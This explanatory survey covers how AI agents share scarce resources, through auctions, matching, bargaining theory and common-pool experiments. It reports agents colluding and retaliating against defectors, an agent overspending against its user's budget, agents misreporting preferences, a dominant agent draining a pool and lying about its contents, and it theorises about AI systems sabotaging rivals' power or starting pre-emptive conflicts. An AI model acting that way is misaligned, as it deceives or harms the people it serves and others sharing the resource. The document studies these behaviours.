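A resource such as chip time is easy to divide, so an auction doesn't need a single winner. Under the Kelly mechanism, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, each agent's share of the resource equals its share of the total bids. If three agents bid 6, 3 and 1 for 100 hours of chip time, they get 60, 30 and 10 hours. If the third agent raises its bid to 6, the total becomes 15 and the split changes to 40, 20 and 40.

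The result is efficient if bidders treat the price as fixed, but a large bidder will notice that its own bid raises the price. Suppose Ada values each hour at $2, Bo values each at $1, and both bid real money. The best outcome gives Ada all 100 hours, worth $200. If both bid strategically, Ada bids $44.44 and Bo bids $22.22, so Ada gets about 67 hours and Bo gets 33. Their total value is about $167, or 17% less than the maximum. Ada pays 67 cents per hour for hours that are worth $2 each to her, but she won't bid more because a higher bid would also raise the price of the hours she already gets.

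*On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) credits Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis with proving that strategic bidding can waste at most 25% of the possible value, provided that each extra hour is worth no more to a user than the one before. The worst case occurs when Ada faces a crowd of small bidders who each value an hour at $1. They push the price up to $1, Ada stops at 50 hours, and the total value is $150.

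The guarantee is weaker if bidders have limited budgets. In that case, the same paper shows only that the auction achieves at least 38% of the best result, though actual losses may be much smaller. The guarantee is also weaker if the supplier can add capacity at a rising cost, for which *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* puts the maximum loss at 34%.

All of this assumes that bidders can keep whatever money they don't bid. If they bid with points that have no outside use, an agent should spend all of them and only has to decide where. In *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, Feldman, Lai and Zhang study users who spread equal budgets over several machines. Suppose one user values the first machine at 80 and the second at 20, and another user values them the other way round. In equilibrium, each bids 80 points on their favourite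 machine and 20 on the other, and gets 80% of the favourite and 20% of the other, worth 68 in total. Each would get 80 if they both took their favourite machine outright, so they lose 15%. Neither wants to move any points, though, because someone who already has 80% of a machine gains little from bidding more on it.

With two users, the system always passes the envy test and achieves at least 75% of the maximum total value. With many users, that percentage can be much lower. Suppose there are 10 machines, 100 generalists who value them all equally, and 10 specialists who each need a different machine. The generalists spread their points evenly, each specialist gets an eleventh of the machine they need, and the total value is only 18% of the maximum. But reaching the maximum would mean giving the specialists everything and the generalists nothing, so total value is a poor guide for a system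 meant to treat people equally.

Typical cases are much better than the worst case. In Feldman and colleagues' simulations, with 100 machines and up to 150 users, the equilibrium achieved about 90% of the maximum value, and every user valued their own share at least 97% as highly as anyone else's.

*The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) proves that when users have limited budgets, no mechanism in the class it studies can always achieve the best result. The paper counts each user's benefit only up to what that user can pay. By this measure, these mechanisms can guarantee at most two-thirds of the maximum with two users, and only about half with many users.

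### What happened when language models took part

These results describe agents that calculate their best bids, and language models may not behave that way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play the Kelly game. When prompted to maximize profit in the current round only, the agents settled on the bids that theory predicts. In a two-agent game where the whole resource was worth 2, each agent bid 0.5, got half the resource and made a profit of 0.5.

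Another prompt covered ten rounds and included an explanation that bidders would get the same shares for less money if they all cut their bids by the same factor. One agent dropped its bid to 0.1 and the other bid 0.2. The lower bidder got only a third of the resource, but its profit rose to 0.57. It kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that each would make a profit of 0.9 if the other agent matched it.

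Yao and colleagues call this cooperation and say it leads to the best outcome for the group, but their group excludes the seller of the resource. When both agents bid 0.1 instead of 0.5, they still get half each, and the seller's income falls by 80%. That loss is harmless if the bids are points with no other use, but not if the money was supposed to pay for more chips. The prompt also told the agents to aim for low bids and punish anyone who took advantage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can collude when asked to, but weak evidence that they would do it unprompted.

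In games with more than two agents, those that could see only the total of all bids behaved erratically, even though they needed only the total to calculate their profit. This is a concern for Feldman and colleagues' system, which reveals only totals so that users can keep their bids private.

Miller and Drexler expected markets to work even with simple traders. They pointed to laboratory experiments in which people who could only make and accept offers quickly reached the right price, and to software that did about as well by following simple rules. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the best-known of these experiments, which the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. It used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, as on a stock exchange.

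Struski and colleagues ran ten markets of five rounds for each of three language models. In each market, eleven buyers had secret maximum prices and eleven sellers had secret minimum prices, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. An efficient market would have six trades a round at $2.00. The price error in the table is how far prices typically were from $2.00.

| Traders | Price error, round 1 | Price error, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
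|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | $2.24 | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | $1.82 | 3.5 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | $2.13 | 6.2 | 91% |
| People in 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | $2.03 | 6 | – |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, moved fairly steadily towards the right price, but it was still less accurate in the last round than people were by the second. The agents mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents usually refused to trade until the best offers to buy and sell had almost met, so rounds reached their limit of 300 turns before all the profitable trades had been made. In the fourth round, their markets captured only 36% of the possible gains.

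Some of this may be easy to fix. The prompt set maximum profit as the goal and included no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. More turns might also have helped. Smith's figures come from a single group of people. But slow trading is a problem when the good is an hour of chip time, because nobody can use the hour after it has passed.

Language models sometimes bid better than simple software. *BLAST* (2026) tested agents that bid for radio frequencies, including in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and so gains nothing by bidding less than the frequency is worth to it. When the agents' needs differed, the language models achieved 65% of the possible value, compared with 55% for a bidder that followed fixed rules. When their needs were the same, the models achieved 71%, compared with 75% for the fixed-rule bidder, and made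 about four times as many trades.

Some goods, such as nursery places, are hard to divide, and many societies prefer not to sell them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared free negotiation with five rules for assigning such places. In each trial, five agents acting as job seekers, school pupils or parents sought five places. Hoshino and colleagues ran every setting 100 times, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

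Under one of the rules, deferred acceptance, each applicant submits a ranked list. Each school provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen so far and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. The result is stable if no applicant and school would both prefer each other to their matches. In every setting, at least 86% of the results were stable, compared with at most 60% when agents negotiated in random pairs.

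Another rule lets applicants choose in a random order. In at least 99% of trials with this rule, no applicant could have done better without another doing worse. Negotiation in random pairs achieved this at most 46% of the time. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, and in a few settings nearly all their results were stable.

An applicant can't gain by lying under either rule, and the agents nearly always told the truth. In the two settings that matched an earlier experiment with people, 95% of the agents' preference lists under deferred acceptance were honest, compared with about 55% of the people's. But Gemini agents often misreported under another rule, top trading cycles, where lying can't help either. GPT agents were also less honest when the prompt described a job market instead of a school or nursery, although the rules were identical.

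These results and those from the double auctions favour systems in which an agent submits one honest report and a fixed rule determines the outcome, because the agent then has little chance to haggle badly. However, Hoshino and colleagues made the matching task easier in an important way by giving each agent its preferences. An agent with a real user would first have to find out what that person wanted.

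### Equal points or money

Giving users equal points stops rich users from outbidding everyone else, but it doesn't account for some people needing a resource more than others. Song calculates the resulting loss in total benefit when points can buy only one resource. Everyone then spends all their points and gets an equal share, which maximises total benefit only if everyone wants the resource equally strongly. Otherwise, maximising it requires giving each user points in proportion to how strongly they want the resource.

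Suppose one user wants chip time three times as strongly as another, and for both of them each doubling of their share adds the same benefit as the last. The best split is 75 to 25, but equal points give 50 to 50. Song's formula for the loss, per unit of total want, is:

loss = sum over all users of θ × ln(N × θ)

N is the number of users, and θ is each user's share of the total want. In this example, the loss is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or 0.131. This is as bad as throwing away 12% of the resource and splitting the rest perfectly. If one user wants the resource nine times as strongly as the other, the loss is equivalent to throwing away 31%.

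Points waste less when they have several uses. Mira and Tom could each buy more of what they wanted more, and an agent could save points for its user's busy weeks. But if points never expired, an agent could hoard them for a year and then take most of the chips for a week.

None of this helps a user who needs more of everything, as a hospital does compared with a hobbyist. The system's operators could give more points to users with greater needs, but then everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Song notes that getting honest reports would require another mechanism.

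If agents bid with money, the hospital could pay more, and someone who would rather have $20 than an hour of chip time could sell the hour. But $20 means much less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a high bid is an unreliable sign of need. Song simulated 500 people and found that money did better than equal points only when people with more purchasing power tended to own less of the scarce asset. In reality, rich people usually own more of most assets, which favours points, although the simulated economy is too artificial to show by how much.

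### How an equal start could become unequal

Users with equal budgets can still have agents of unequal quality. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more cleverly and get more out of what they win. Simple rules reduce the first advantage, since clever bidding brings no benefit in a second-price auction or under deferred acceptance. Feldman and colleagues provide a short method for calculating the best bids, which the operator of a shared system could offer to everyone. The second advantage is harder to remove, because equal shares of chip time will produce unequal results if one agent gets twice as much work out of each hour.

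Agents may use up the resource they are competing for. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", like the high-frequency trading of shares, as users look for agents that can get them better deals. An agent that spent nine hours of chip time bargaining to win ten more would gain one hour, while its rivals would lose ten. People who had no agent or didn't want one would get nothing unless the system set something aside for them.

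Collusion could also undo the equal start, though proportional sharing offers some protection against it. If the agents that bid 6 and 3 in the earlier example agreed to cut their bids to 2 and 1, the third agent's bid of 1 would win 25 hours instead of 10, so the deal works well only if everyone joins. An auction for a single appointment is easier to rig, because only the agents with the highest bids need to agree.

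Agents may be able to sustain such deals. Yao and colleagues also tested a game in which two producers earn more if both hold back output. Within five rounds, the agents cut production from 5 units each to 3.75, the most profitable level for the pair. When the experimenters made one producer break the arrangement, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 once the first cut its output.

Proving collusion would be difficult. Investigators often treat prices above the competitive level as a warning sign, but Struski and colleagues point out that language models may miss that level without colluding. In their GPT-5.4 mini markets, the average price was above $2.00 in every round, which clumsy trading could explain as well as collusion could.

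Users can also trade their bidding points for ordinary money. Suppose 1,000 users have 100 points each, and one of them buys half the points of 200 others. The buyer now holds 10,100 points, about 10% of the total instead of 0.1%. Tomašev and colleagues discuss banning such trades or capping them at a low level. A ban would be hard to enforce, because the buyer could privately pay people to have their agents bid on the buyer's behalf. It would also stop poor users from selling points when they would rather have the cash. A low cap seems better, since it lets people sell some points without letting anyone buy a large share of the total.

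Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, so that people can't collect several budgets under false names. Some existing systems scan people's irises, while others check whether verified people vouch for a newcomer. These checks wouldn't stop real people from selling their points to the same buyer.

Someone also has to decide who gets a budget. If only individuals received one, a hospital would have nothing to bid with unless its patients or the government contributed. If every organisation received one, a company could multiply its points by splitting into ten companies. Altman's idea of a compute budget for everyone on Earth would raise the same problem.

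Dworkin's survivors could start as equals because nobody owned the island. Chips, datasets and power stations already have owners, who have sold much of the future output under contract. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials, such as sharing out a campus's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. A university or city could run such a trial because it already controls the resource. Nobody has that authority over the world's chips, so the companies and governments that hold them would have to negotiate how much each put into a shared pool.

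## Bargaining between AI agents: Project Deal and the theory behind it

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers in the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what prices they would accept. Each volunteer got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. People later brought in the goods and swapped them.

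### Better agents got better prices

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
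| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but possibly by luck |

The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost sellers about 13% of that and buyers about 12%. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

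People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This ranking is weak evidence that people couldn't tell the difference, because the sample is too small to distinguish a modest preference from none. They were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and a few dollars may matter less than whether the agent bought something nice. An ordinary customer would find a bad agent even harder to spot, because they see only one deal, while the volunteers could compare all four markets.

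The sample was also unusual because the volunteers all worked for an AI company, traded cheap things with colleagues, and had little reason to cheat each other. Only 52 of them finished the survey. Anthropic also benefits if customers believe a stronger model earns back its cost.

Other experiments support the general finding but not the size of the gap. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more in simulated shopping. Some agents ignored their instructions. One bought an iPhone that usually cost $1,000 for $900, although its user had hoped to spend $500.

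Which company made a model can matter more than how capable the model is. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a GPT-5 mini buyer got 35.2%, so the stronger model did better within the same family. But Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models. The clearest benefit of a capable model was avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest models agreed to such contracts 19.2% of the time, and the strongest never did.

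An agent that can wait has an advantage that rude messages don't provide. In Project Deal, telling an agent to be tough made no clear difference. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the prompts assigned each side a level of patience that both agents knew, and these levels explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design could account for.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has since consulted law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

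### How Nash's theory divides the gains

Project Deal shows what happens when one side bargains better. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out what to expect when both sides are equally skilled, assuming they are also fully rational and know each other's preferences. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if they don't agree, and its gain is whatever the deal adds to that.

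Nash set four conditions for a reasonable outcome. The bargainers shouldn't accept a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result, and neither should changing the units each side uses to measure its benefit. Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

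In a sale for money, the rule splits the gain equally. If a seller would accept $40 for a bike and a buyer would pay up to $80, the price should be $60. Each then gains $20, and the product of their gains is 400. At $50, the seller would gain $10 and the buyer $30, and the product would be only 300.

Now suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of computing time. The first agent's principal values it in proportion to its quantity, so twice as much is twice as good. The other principal's benefit is the square root of the quantity, so it takes four times as much to be twice as good. Neither gets anything without a deal. If the first agent gets x units, the product of their gains is:

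x × √(100 − x)

An even split gives 50 × 7.07, or 354. An 80–20 split in the first agent's favor gives 358. The highest value, 385, comes at about 67 units for the first agent and 33 for the second. At an even split, moving one unit to the first agent raises its gain by 2% and lowers the second agent's by only 1%, so the product rises. At 67 to 33, the two percentages are equal.

If the first agent can secure 20 units on its own, its gain from a deal is only x − 20, and the best split becomes about 73 to 27. The table shows results for other fallbacks.

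| First agent's fallback | Second agent's fallback | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 33 |
| 20 | 0 | 73 | 27 |
| 0 | 20 | 44 | 56 |
| 20 | 20 | 53 | 47 |

In the second row, the first agent gets more because it has a fallback, even though it never uses it. A fallback helps the second agent far more than the first, because the second agent's principal values the first few units most and would be desperate to get them without a fallback.

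AI agents respond to this kind of power too. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that, with every model it tested, buyers did worse against a monopoly seller. The order of offers can also confer power. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten recent models. When GPT-5.1 agents knew each other's limits and could exchange only one offer and one reply, sellers took 97.3% of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4% if the buyer made it.

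Nash's rule is better as a prediction than as a standard of fairness. It favours the principal whose benefit from additional resources levels off more slowly, which would help an AI system with an insatiable goal. It also takes the fallbacks as given, whereas an auction with equal budgets is at least meant to start everyone in the same position. Other reasonable rules give different splits. Under one proposed by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could get, and the split without fallbacks would be 62 to 38.

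Nash's 1950 model also assumes that neither side can harm the other without its consent. An AI system that could cut off a rival's electricity would break that assumption, because it could worsen the rival's fallback and then demand a larger share.

### Why both sides can lose a deal they wanted

A lopsided deal may still be better for both sides than none. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries go to war when both would be better off with a settlement. In one of his examples, two sides dispute $100. A war would cost each side $20, and each has a 50% chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

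They may fail to find a deal because each side knows things the other doesn't. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. In this example, a deal is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140%. They could compare evidence, but a weak side gains by pretending to be strong, so an honest claim of strength is hard to believe.

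The computing example has the same problem. If the second agent convinced the first that its own principal also valued computing time in proportion to the amount received, Nash's rule would give the second agent 50 units instead of 33. The first agent should therefore doubt any such claim, even if it is true.

A deal can also fail because one side will later have a reason to break it. Suppose two AI systems dispute a group of chips that will supply 100 units of computing a year for ten years. If they fight, each loses 20 units and the winner gets all the chips. At even odds, each would get an average of 480 units by fighting, so both would prefer to split the computing equally and get 500.

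But suppose the first system will be stronger from the second year on, with a 90% chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 790 of the remaining 900 units to it, so it could demand at least that much. The second system could expect at most 100 units in the first year and 110 after that. It would do better by attacking now, unless the first system can bind itself to keep sharing equally.

Power could shift this quickly in an economy that doubled every year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

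Fearon's third explanation is that some goods can't be divided, but he finds it less convincing than the others. People can usually pay the loser, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to hand out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have alternated, but political custom ruled that out. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that cases of indivisibility are really commitment problems. A lottery, for instance, prevents a fight only if the loser can be relied on to accept the result.

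### What AI systems could ease or worsen

Allocating goods that can't be divided is probably the easiest of these problems for AI agents. If two agents want the same appointment, they can draw lots or arrange a side payment in seconds, and a platform can enforce the result. When the stakes are larger, such as who controls a country's most powerful AI system, there may be nobody able to enforce the result.

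AI agents might also be able to share secrets in ways that people can't, since a human buyer can't inspect a salesman's intentions. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study computer agents that can read each other's code and set conditions on what they reveal. For example, a buyer's agent might reveal the most it would pay only to a seller's agent whose code guarantees an even split of the gains.

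This only works if the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* argues that credible promises and disclosure would probably prevent some conflicts between advanced AI systems. But it also notes that both face basic computational obstacles, and that rivals may find such tools too risky to adopt early in a race. The tools also would not stop a system that preferred conflict.

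Giving agents more information can even make outcomes worse. Erdogan and colleagues ran small auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values and costs, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and many trades that would have helped both sides fell through. In two-sided trading with ten kinds of resource, however, exact information improved the results of nine of the ten models by helping agents find good exchanges among a huge number of possibilities.

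Being able to prove a fact can also be a disadvantage. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) shows that in some games, adding an AI that can publicly prove what it knows leaves one player worse off on average, because the AI can't credibly promise to stay silent. Something similar could happen to shoppers. If agents could prove that their users had small budgets, sellers would assume that anyone whose agent said nothing was rich.

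Today's agents lose more from delay than from failing to agree. Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, even though only the buyer knew the true demand. But they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers, and the delay eliminated 21 to 34% of the possible gains at the discount rates the experiment assumed. Actual losses would depend on how urgent the deal was.

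AI could make promises more reliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether a country with very powerful AI could reassure other countries by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its models follow. The other countries would need to check that the models followed those rules, but neither the checking nor the training that teaches models to follow them is dependable yet.

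However, the same tools would make threats more believable. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment. They also warn of "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself first. Suppose both agents in the computing example irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 67 units. Together they demand 134 units when only 100 are available, so neither gets anything. These tools seem most likely to help where agents can agree on terms before either one locks in a demand.

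### One AI system with several principals

People could avoid some of this by sharing an AI system instead of sending rival agents to bargain. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' tests, a mediator proposed deals that maximised the total gains, but both agents had to accept them. When the mediator had exact information about both sides, it came close to the best possible result. On a much larger scale, *TASRA* (2023) suggests that ways to share control of powerful AI systems could help prevent wars over how to use them.

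A shared system needs a rule for whom to favour. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi applies when the principals agree on how likely each outcome is. Any plan that can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off then maximises a weighted sum:

w₁ × first principal's benefit + w₂ × second principal's benefit

The weights w₁ and w₂ stay fixed. In the computing example, the 67-to-33 split results if the second principal's weight is about 11.5 times the first's. Equal weights would give the second principal only a quarter of one unit, even though they sound fairer. This happens because the second principal's benefit can reach only 10, the square root of 100, while the first's can reach 100. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the principals still have to bargain over them.

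Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that when the principals hold different beliefs, fixed weights are no longer best by the principals' own estimates. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself, but both would rather the robot give the whole cake to whoever is right than split it.

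| Robot's rule | Benefit Alice expects | Benefit Bob expects | Actual combined benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it all to whoever was right | 27 | 27 | 30 |

A system with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. Critch and Russell prove that the robot must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the robot later observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. A second observation with the same probabilities would make it 81 to 1. Smaller disagreements also compound. If Alice gave 60% to each of ten events, Bob gave each 40%, and all ten happened, her weight would be about 58 times his. If they had agreed on the probabilities, their relative weights would have stayed the same.

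Critch and Russell hope this would make shared systems more attractive. Two countries that can't agree on a joint AI system may each build their own and race to finish first, which leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. They might agree to share a system that let each country bet on its own predictions.

The table's last column shows a serious problem with this. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 between them, but the bet can produce only 30. If red and green are equally likely, each will get 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get by splitting the cake. They both like the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. Helping them compare evidence first would often be better. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they leave designing better ways to share information to future work.

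Good predictions are also a strange reason to give someone more weight. Suppose a hospital and an investment firm share a computing system, and the firm has better forecasters. The firm's weight would grow with each successful prediction, although the hospital's patients would still need the computers just as much. The system would also have to learn what each principal believed and wanted, and both might lie about it. Researchers already find it very hard to align a system with one person's values.

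The commitment problem also remains. Once Bob's weight has fallen to a ninth of Alice's, he has good reason to quit the arrangement and get his own robot. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if people still honour them after losing the bet, and their model leaves out any control the principals keep over the system once it is running. Limiting how far the weights could move would give Bob more reason to stay, but would make the arrangement less attractive to both at the start.

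## AI agents drawing on a shared pool without prices

AI agents also share resources when no one is there to run an auction and the agents can't hold each other to a deal. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of web crawlers that collect training data for language models. Crawlers competing to download from small code-hosting websites sent so many requests that some of the sites went down, which left the crawlers without the data too.

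The websites were a common pool, since many crawlers could draw on them and nobody limited how much each one took. Common pools are easily overused because each user gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the harm.

### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation of this problem called GovSim. In its best-known version, five AI agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out.

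The agents can keep catching at most 50 tons a month, or 10 each, because the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100. If each agent takes 15, only 25 tons remain, and these grow to 50. Another month of fishing at that rate empties the lake. Each agent ends up with 25 tons in total, compared with 120 tons from a year of taking 10 a month.

But each agent can gain by taking more than 10 tons. Suppose four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 15. The lake recovers to only 90 tons, so the group has to cut its next catch to 40 to bring the stock back to 100. If they share the cut equally, each gives up 2 tons. The fifth agent still ends up 3 tons ahead, while each of the others ends up 2 tons behind. With 50 agents on a lake ten times as large, an agent that took 5 extra tons would give up only 0.2 tons in the next catch.

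In 2024, none of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested could manage a shared resource reliably. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. These models are long out of date, but some of the side experiments are still informative. When the stronger models couldn't talk to each other, they overused the resource by 22%. Adding a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents cut the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months from 53% to 33%.

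Adding one sentence to each agent's memory made the resource last about four months longer on average. The sentence described what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, and was meant to prompt the moral question "What if everybody does that?" However, it also gave the agents the exact sustainable catch, so it may have helped only because they no longer had to calculate that amount.

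### The energy experiment

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave newer models a resource they needed in order to keep operating. Each of four agents manages the electricity of a small producer, such as a household with solar panels. The producer has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare each day and needs 10 at night, so it is 2.75 short even if it stores all of its surplus in its own battery. Together the four need 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve, which can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. If their requests exceed what the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price. Each agent can also switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible use.

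The reserve refills itself every day according to a formula from fishery science:

refill = r × S × (1 − S ÷ 60)

S is the energy in the reserve, and r sets how fast it refills. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full. An empty reserve doesn't refill, just as fish can't repopulate a lake once none are left. Heavy use also gradually reduces the reserve's capacity.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prompted each agent to keep its own service running throughout the run. They warned the agents that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, but didn't tell them to preserve it. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected refill, but they couldn't talk to one another or see one another's requests. All four agents in a run used the same model. The researchers ran each condition ten times per model, with 24 rounds per run.

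The controls are the most useful part of the design. Only the refill speed changed between the four main conditions. The last three columns of the table show how far below half full the reserve was, on average, at the end of each night.

| Condition | Need per night | Largest refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 11 kWh | 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
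| Exactly enough | 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Shortage | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| Larger shortage | 11 kWh | 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

In the larger shortage, the reserve ran almost empty in 29 of 30 runs. The GPT agents emptied it in all ten of their runs, although their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged only 4% more than the largest refill. Even a small excess pulls the reserve below half full, where it refills more slowly, so the same requests then drain it faster.

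The agents could have avoided this with a small cut in their electricity use. In the larger shortage they needed 1.83 kWh a night more than the reserve could replace, so each had to switch off only about 0.46 of its 3 flexible kWh. Instead they protected their service early on and had to buy expensive grid electricity later. They bought between 93% and 99% of it in the second half of the run.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve, even in the larger shortage, if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. At 90%, they would run it down about as far as the Grok agents did. The calculation covers only simple strategies that never change during a run. The agents behaved like impatient users, but the experiment doesn't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood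 the refill or failed to coordinate. More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but didn't help GPT or Grok.

### When plenty is enough

In this experiment, the agents left the reserve intact when it could meet their needs, even with nothing to spare. The models and instructions were the same as in the shortage runs, which is good evidence that the shortage caused the overuse. A prompt that made agents greedy in general would also have caused overuse in the first two rows of the table.

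But the rules also stopped agents from drawing more than they needed that night, so nobody could hoard. A surplus gave much less protection in a fishing simulation from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Five agents each needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game and could save any extra. The lake could supply 50 units a round, 43% more than the 35 they needed, but only 52.5% of the groups got through 12 rounds without starvation or collapse. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so the comparison is rough. It suggests, though, that a surplus protects a pool only if users stop taking when they have enough, which an agent with an insatiable goal wouldn't do.

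Abundance depends on demand as well as supply. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sped up the refill but raised demand enough to keep the larger shortage, all three models depleted the reserve even further. The agents needed 80% of the largest refill in the abundance condition and 110% in the smaller shortage. Demand growing at 3% a year would take nearly 11 years to rise that much. If demand doubled every year along with the economy, it would take less than six months, so agents that had shared a pool peacefully could start to drain it before anyone had agreed on limits.

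### An agent that can take what is left

Users of a real pool rarely have equal power. A cloud company that runs its own agents on the servers it rents out can see what its customers use and take the rest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) simulates this with four agents and a $120 pool. The money left in the pool doubles each round, up to $120. In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take at most $30 each. In another version, a "king" sees what the other three have taken and can then take everything left.

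Five of the six models in Borah's main comparison preserved the pool for all 12 rounds in every run of the equal version. Agents also earned money each round from whatever they left in the pool, which made the task easier in that respect than the 2024 one and may explain part of the apparent big improvement since then. With a king, four of the six never preserved the pool. Across all 11 models in the study, the survival rate fell by an average of 73% with a king, and by 87% when the king could also lie about how much the pool contained.

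Limiting how much the powerful agent could take made a large difference. In a third version, a "boss" also moved last but could take no more than $30. GPT-5 preserved the pool in all five runs with a boss and in none with a king.

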